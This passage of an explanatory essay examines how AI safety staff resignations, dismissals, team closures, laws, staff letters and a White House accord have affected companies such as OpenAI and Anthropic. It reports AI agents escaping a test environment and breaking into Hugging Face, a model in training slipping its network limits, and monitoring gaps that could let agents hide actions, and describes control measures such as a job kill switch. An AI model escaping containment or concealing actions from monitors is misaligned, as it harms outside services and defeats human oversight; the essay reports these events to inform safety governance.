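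The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks a better test is whether OpenAI meets another of the letter's requests, to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anyone inside the company will be able to see whether it does.

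Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they may have made it riskier for staff to speak up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reported that Korbak had posted weeks earlier that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. Colleagues who don't know which rule he broke can protect themselves only by avoiding anything resembling what he did. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company used a minor leak as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason.

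### Teams that companies closed

Sometimes the company ends the job. Five closures between 2023 and 2026 got particular attention.

| Team | When | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the last seven |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most moved to generative AI products |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI moved those who remained into other research teams |
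| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | The leader left and the others joined other teams |
| OpenAI, mission alignment | February 2026 | OpenAI reassigned six or seven people and made the leader its "chief futurist" |

Microsoft's team had about 30 members in 2020. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that when Microsoft cut it to seven in 2022, a vice-president told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. This is unusually direct evidence for the second premise. But Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and was still running a large review process three years later, so closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work.

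Companies that disband a safety team usually say they are spreading its expertise across the company. This may help, since ethics staff have had their best results when they joined a product early, and an alignment researcher who sits with the engineers will hear about a new model much sooner. But she will also report to someone who has a launch date to meet. And once the team is gone, no one may be responsible for judging the company's preparations as a whole. At OpenAI, that was the job of the AGI Readiness team. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He also wanted more freedom to publish and expected to have it outside the company.

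Closures and resignations can lead to more resignations. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left OpenAI soon after he did. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was unhappy with how the culture had changed since so many important colleagues had gone. Hirschman's railway similarly lost the customers who complained, but one customer's departure didn't give the others a reason to leave.

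### Jan Leike's resignation

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned in the same week of May 2024. Ilya Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, but Jan Leike criticised the company in a series of posts on 17 May.

According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, a former OpenAI leader called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to learn to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He wanted OpenAI to spend far more of its effort preparing for its next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. He wrote that OpenAI had to become a company that put safety first.

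Leike described two obstacles, the shortage of compute behind the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge and the company's leadership. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

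Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote a longer answer. They said nobody had a proven playbook for the path to AGI, and that OpenAI would need careful testing, excellent security and a close connection between its safety and capabilities work. They didn't give any figures for compute or staff.

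Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI set up its board's Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to delay releases. This is the best evidence that Leike's exit achieved something, since the power to delay releases is a significant concession. But it is hard to say how much his exit contributed, because OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of November 2023 and a scandal about its treatment of departing employees, and might have created a committee anyway.

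There is little evidence that Leike's resignation changed the things he had listed. OpenAI has never published figures showing that alignment research got a larger share of compute after he left. It did introduce expensive monitoring, which was on his list, but only in 2026, two years after he resigned and weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That accident seems to have prompted the monitoring.

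Leike's exit from OpenAI may have helped adoption more at Anthropic than at OpenAI. He joined Anthropic within the month and later helped to make its classifiers run with much less compute. He left OpenAI to do such research, and OpenAI can now use it because Anthropic published the method.

### The agreements that kept people quiet

In the week of Leike's posts, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between their shares and their right to criticise the company.

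1. OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which vested over several years, meaning that it became theirs in stages.
2. When an employee left, OpenAI gave her a separation agreement that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.
3. The agreement was itself confidential, so if she signed it she couldn't tell anyone why she was keeping quiet.
4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the promise, she could lose equity that had already vested.

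The practice went back to at least 2019. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, told Piper about it.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to do this and carried his signature. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. In June it also agreed to let former employees sell their shares on the same terms as current ones. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance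 agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and released the people who had signed them from those clauses.

No other departure changed a company's decision as clearly or as fast as Kokotajlo's. He had evidence that anyone could read, and he objected to a specific clause that OpenAI could quickly delete. The clause also threatened the savings of nearly everyone who worked there, so even employees who had never thought much about alignment had a reason to be angry. Leike had none of these advantages. Kokotajlo's case is compatible with the fifth premise, which is only that leaving *seldom* works. It also fits the wider argument that companies adopt measures that require little of them, since the change took almost no compute and caused almost no delay.

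The change still mattered a great deal, because people who left OpenAI after May 2024 could say why. The silence of those who left earlier is weak evidence that they were content. Some probably were, but others had signed agreements not to criticise the company.

### Warnings from people who left

Kokotajlo had quit in April 2024, saying that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Fortune (2024) lists eight more people who had left by that August, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work when Leike left. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people working on the safety of AGI to about 16. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described them as individuals giving up one by one. But the departures shouldn't all be counted as protests, because Schulman, who went to Anthropic, wrote that he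 wasn't leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research.

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI two months earlier, after four years there. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025) and argued that rivals that cut corners could push even a company that wanted to be responsible to speed up. Larch and Maple face the same problem, and no single company could have kept Adler by giving his team a larger budget.

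In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had headed the safeguards research team and led the work on the first constitutional classifiers. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and described how hard he had found it to let values govern actions at Anthropic. He planned to study poetry but didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned with a much more specific complaint, about the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected commercial pressure to weaken these promises, which is a prediction of decoupling.

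Press reports that month included xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the same wave because two of its co-founders had just left, though neither gave safety as a reason. A better example is xAI's small safety team, which lost three people around the start of 2026, including its head of product safety. CNN reported their departure in January, while xAI was being criticised because its chatbot, Grok, had been producing sexualised images of real people. The three didn't say publicly why they had left.

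Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he wasn't safety staff in the strict sense. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any other winner would be less careful.

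Coxon's resignation is the best example of one departure encouraging others to speak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior colleagues publicly backed parts of his warning and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried. Balesni and Wang, then at OpenAI, posted similar warnings that week. OpenAI dismissed them both three weeks later, for reasons it says were unrelated.

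According to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*, Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind after Coxon's announcement, and Joe Benton resigned from Anthropic.

A decision that Coxon changed is much harder to find. His company's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. But the July letter from employees and the break-ins by AI models came first, and would have pushed Anthropic towards a delay without him.

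### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He admitted that such announcements had become a cliché, but he had worked unusually closely on OpenAI's written safety policy. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches.

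In remarks quoted by Mint, Robinson asked for two changes across the industry. First, he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields. Designers of nuclear power stations, for example, assume that equipment will fail and people will make mistakes, so they add backups to keep one error from becoming a disaster. Robinson wanted AI companies to operate with the same redundancy and slow planning. Second, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, he wanted new science to ensure that models "will make safe choices when we aren't looking".

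Robinson thought a habit of mind blocked this more than any one executive did. OpenAI practises what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this came from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", and that it more or less guaranteed failures. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a model in training got around its network restrictions. According to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, the monitoring system in the second case alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have.

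Engineering leaders fairly argue that releasing early reveals faults nobody predicted. Robinson replied that this works only as long as the company can try again after every fault. He cited Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and warned that a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, Robinson argued, companies can't rely on correcting their mistakes afterwards.

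Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he had considered staying to fight for a change in OpenAI's thinking, but judged this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast. In Hirschman's terms, he left because he thought voice had stopped working. Others at OpenAI had been trying voice: *The New York Times* reported that September that employees had raised worries with executives about security and model monitoring before agents escaped their test environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*.

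OpenAI responded that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said, in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* also carries. OpenAI had indeed done both only weeks before. But it halted training after an incident, which is the approach Robinson was criticising. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra counts more in OpenAI's favour, because internal tests caught the model's problems before customers did.

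The layered approach to risk that OpenAI described that November is at least in the spirit of what he wanted. But the company had been tightening containment since the summer, so his essay probably had little to do with it. On his second demand, OpenAI replied that it wouldn't let models become more capable than it could safely manage, which leaves OpenAI to decide what it can manage. In August, it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

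Robinson's testimony also has a weakness. In the published accounts, he describes a culture and cites incidents that OpenAI had already disclosed, but he doesn't name a proposal of his that an executive refused. Readers therefore can't check whether his colleagues ignored good advice or heard it and had reasons to disagree.

### Why people leave

Buck Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough. Most found it very unpleasant to work there and thought their research would go better elsewhere. He wouldn't usually say that they left in protest, and most haven't directly criticised the companies since.

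Others in the same discussion, in early 2025, read the evidence differently. One thought that only one or two safety staff had ever quit in protest at safety policies, and that none of them had seen staying as a real option. Another counted about six who had called out OpenAI's reckless attitude to risk when they announced their departure, quite strongly by normal professional standards. Both claims can be true, because a person can leave because she is miserable and still use her departure to protest.

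The former OpenAI researcher who thought many safety policies were mostly for show wrote that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason he left, but that bad safety policies were not. If they had been, he wrote, he would have tried harder to find out what security OpenAI already had and would have raised specific objections before leaving. He considered the non-disparagement agreements a matter of how the company was run, though he accepted that others might call them a safety policy.

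If many safety staff left because they didn't trust their leaders, better frameworks alone wouldn't have kept them. A release policy depends on the honesty of whoever applies it, and an employee who doesn't trust her leaders will expect them to reinterpret any rule they dislike.

Shlegeris's account is less reassuring for the companies than it may sound, because a company's treatment of safety work can be what makes working there unpleasant. A team that has to ask for compute every quarter, and is usually refused, will find the job miserable and will correctly conclude that it could do better research elsewhere. Leike's exit could accurately be described as a protest, an escape from a bad job and a career move to a better laboratory.

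He mostly advises people thinking of quitting to stay if their company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where one more person adds much less because so many others would try to put reasonable safety techniques into practice. When one of the ten concerned employees in his scenario resigns, the company loses a tenth of the people who might have read the agents' logs, and if she leaves quietly, there is no public warning to make up for it.

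### How much a resignation shows

A count of public resignations can easily mislead because it leaves out the staff who stay. Suppose one company, Cedar, employs 200 safety staff and usually listens to them, and each has a 2% chance in any year of resigning with a public warning. Another, Hawthorn, employs ten and ignores them, and each has a 10% chance. Cedar can expect four such resignations a year and Hawthorn one, with a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that Hawthorn has none. Someone judging by headlines would think Cedar, the more careful company, was much worse.

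OpenAI and Anthropic hired many people because those people were worried about AI, so the two companies were likely to have more of these resignations than a company that hired no one with such worries. xAI's safety team was so small that three departures made a serious difference to it, but those departures got far less attention than Coxon's.

Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's safety staff fell from 30 people to 16 is more informative than a list of names because it gives a rate. But it is one former employee's estimate, and turnover is high throughout the industry. A fair comparison would require the rate at which engineers with no interest in safety were leaving OpenAI over the same months.

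People who leave also differ from those who stay. They may have already been more worried, been treated worse, or been rich enough to go without a salary. Those who stay may be satisfied, waiting for shares to vest, hoping to be useful later, or afraid. Before September 2026, an outsider might have taken Hubinger's and Marks's continued employment as a sign that Anthropic's experts weren't especially alarmed.

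A departing employee's account is more informative than the departure itself, provided others can check it. Kokotajlo's account of the exit agreements held up because Piper could get the documents. Leike's complaint about compute became much more credible when six other people described the refused requests. Sharma may have had equally good reasons for leaving, but he didn't say what they were, so his letter gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

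## What outside pressure has made companies do

People outside an AI company have powers that its safety staff lack. A government can fine the company, customers can leave it, and the victim of an accident can go to the press. In Shlegeris's terms, outsiders can supply the pressure when a company's leaders don't. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced a serious security incident, new laws, a letter signed by more than a thousand employees and a White House accord, and both changed their practices. Because these pressures overlapped, it is often hard to tell which one caused a particular change, or whether the company would have made it anyway.

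### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let each job resume once it met stricter rules. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

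The pauses soon ended, but the new controls lasted longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

| What OpenAI did | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Over |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Over |
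| Extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its strongest models use tools | Announced in August | In use, though outside reviewers found gaps |
| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Over |
| Built a central system for stopping research jobs | Announced in November | In use, with no independent test results |
| Kept frontier training off the live internet | Restated in November | Still the policy |

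The September pause followed an early test of the August rules. Under those rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the monitoring system's most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI admitted there had been confusion about whether the run should have stopped. If this was the most serious kind of alert, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed, even though the company had good reason to be careful that month.

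OpenAI responded with a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, which the software that produces the model's output checks with Control Room before it continues. Once someone cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models. Research jobs that use agents also need an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough.

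Control Room is much closer to a technical lock than to a promise, and a product team couldn't get round it just by forgetting to ask. But it acts only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job, and that decision was part of the problem in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

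Outsiders have checked some of the other controls. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified this. OpenAI also found routes to the live internet in its own tests, in which it had agents try to escape. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found none that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

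The break-in is strongly linked to these changes, because OpenAI cited it as a reason. OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The controls also protect OpenAI's systems and reputation, so a leadership that cared little about alignment might have wanted many of them. The episode is good evidence that a company will spend heavily to address a danger after it has caused visible damage, but much weaker evidence about dangers that haven't yet done so, which are the ones alignment staff most need help with.

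The cause of Anthropic's delay in November is harder to identify. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei said no specific incident lay behind it. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In an essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and argued that voluntary action by individual companies wouldn't be enough (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*).

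OpenAI's leaders made a similar complaint within hours. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that they said their own pause had hurt them competitively, and that they had taken such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Larch and Maple had the same problem. OpenAI proposed that every company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability, but it did not say who would enforce this. It suggested basing the level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

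### Publishing a framework and following it

Larch and Maple each lacked assurance that the other would bear the same costs, and a law could provide some. California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks, and New York will do so from January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
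| Main duty | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Assess and reduce severe risks, test models and secure them |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

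California requires a framework from companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors, though the law doesn't require it to hire any. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to write a framework, give it to the regulator and, for many models, bring in independent evaluators.

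Birch, the invented company that launched a model its own policy forbade, had published the same policy as Alder, so a duty to publish a framework would have made no difference. A duty to follow the framework would have made the launch illegal. California's law imposes both duties and bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, so it makes some decoupling an offence.

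SB 53 makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but gives it little reason to make a demanding one, because each company still writes its own rules. A Californian company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Birch could therefore have lowered its standard before the launch and stayed within the law. The law also allows revisions like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, which the company announced and explained.

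Vague wording also weakens a legal duty to comply with a safety framework, because the company that wrote the framework has an advantage in arguing about what it means. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

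The clearest documented effect of these laws is that OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, explaining how its practices match the California law and the European code. The laws almost certainly caused this, but it is much less clear that they changed how OpenAI develops models, since the new document applies parts of the company's existing Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the two separate and says that the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. If the legal duty to comply covers only the new document, OpenAI could drop a promise that appears only in the older one without breaching that duty. A court might disagree, but the arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their most ambitious commitments out of the binding document.

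### Protection for staff who report

A regulator that relies on published documents will rarely learn about decoupling unless an employee reports it. California's law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company can't punish them for disclosing a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or authority to investigate.

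A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's directors learned about the test in India when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor, so a formal channel could help keep directors informed.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press. If someone is treated worse after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. A general labour law in New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

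OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 exposes a gap in the Californian law's list. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR, a private non-profit. The law would clearly have covered a report to the attorney general, but it doesn't mention conversations with outside evaluators, on whom companies increasingly depend.

Korbak might have a stronger claim on other grounds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he wrote that he had spent months warning colleagues that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and that he believed it fired him for this. The law can protect warnings made inside a company. He would have to show that his warnings contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have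 fired him anyway. OpenAI hasn't made its evidence public.

Even an employee who wins such a case may wait years, while the effect on colleagues is immediate. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. Requiring employers to give written reasons for dismissing safety staff would be a very small burden and would at least let the remaining staff know what to avoid.

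### Letters from staff

Employees can reduce the risk of speaking up by doing it together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the 13 signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

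Some of the letter's demands were later met. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and California's law, signed 15 months after the letter, requires an anonymous channel. The letter probably helped by giving lawmakers a short list of demands from people who knew the industry. But OpenAI had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in May 2024, before the letter appeared, and the companies never accepted the fourth demand in any general form.

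The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 had 1,386 signatories, according to a post by Jasmine Wang that thezvi quotes. Wang, one of the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier laboratories. The signatories asked the US government to pace AI development, rather than asking their own employers to slow down alone, so employees could sign without wanting their company to lose to a rival.

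Company leaders soon took up the idea. In September, Amodei published an essay on slowing down, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. Staff letters rarely get a stronger endorsement, but this one came out in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody can separate their effects. The signatories also didn't threaten to resign, unlike those of the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. Executives can therefore agree with the 8 to 10% of the workforce who signed and change nothing, because those employees will keep working for them anyway.

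### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

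OpenAI has linked one change to the accord. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published on thezvi, suggests that the terms are useful but narrow.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
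- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The accord may not deserve the credit, because on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, Sam Altman had already promised to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The November terms fall well short of that promise. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety policies. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed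 researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised.

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. A weak voluntary standard can be worse than none if a company adopts it in place of a stronger promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it is too early to say that this has happened here.

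### What other hazardous industries show

One objection to these rules is that they will produce paperwork. *Unsafe at any AUC*, which compares AI with industries that have had major disasters, gives several examples that support this objection. Some American employers responded to rules on sexual harassment with the minimum documentation needed to look compliant. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses caused by rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

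*Unsafe at any AUC* also warns against ordering companies to adopt a safety culture, as if culture could be installed like an operating system. Companies can easily copy the visible parts. One recommended practice is to have a resident critic who looks for ways a project could fail, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have little effect when everyone knows they are only playing a role. In 1986, engineers who really believed it was dangerous to launch the space shuttle Challenger in the cold repeatedly warned against it, but they had no power to stop the launch, and the shuttle exploded.

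Even so, aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry did change. *Unsafe at any AUC* attributes this partly to companies recognising that their survival depended on safety. It argues that when safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, the constraint has to come from outside. In that case, the details of the rules matter a great deal.

One of those details is the size of the penalty. Suppose a law required the monitor that would have cost Rowan $52.5 million in its first year. At $1 million per violation, Rowan could pay 52 fines and still save money by breaking the law. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, so Rowan would expect to save money by complying if it thought the chance of being fined was above 35%. This calculation leaves out bad publicity, which may worry executives more than the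 fine.

Auditors are more useful when they don't depend on the company they are checking. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported levels just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

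Pollution is much easier to measure than alignment, so a recheck would resolve fewer disputes at an AI company. But the experiment is directly relevant to OpenAI's four agreements, because OpenAI chose the assessors and negotiated the scope of their work. An assessor that hopes for a second phase has some reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI in its first report, even if its staff are honest.

Protected reporting works best when it makes admitting a mistake safer than hiding it. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the error was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The AI laws protect people who accuse their employer, but offer little to an engineer who left a network gap open and wants to warn others. Such engineers are probably more common than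 whistleblowers, and the September incident began with this kind of fault.

Software companies already have a way to make executives commit in advance. Engineers who keep large websites running set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to do it openly, and the company then has to review what happened.

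*Unsafe at any AUC* points out that the error budget works because leaders agreed to it beforehand, and they agreed because outages drive customers away. Hidden misbehaviour doesn't have that effect, so a company like Linden would be unlikely to set a similar budget for its hidden-behaviour check. A regulator could require one. It could make Linden set a pass mark before training starts and stop the launch if the model fails. Linden's leaders could still overrule the result and launch, but they would have to send a signed explanation to a regulator they can't dismiss.
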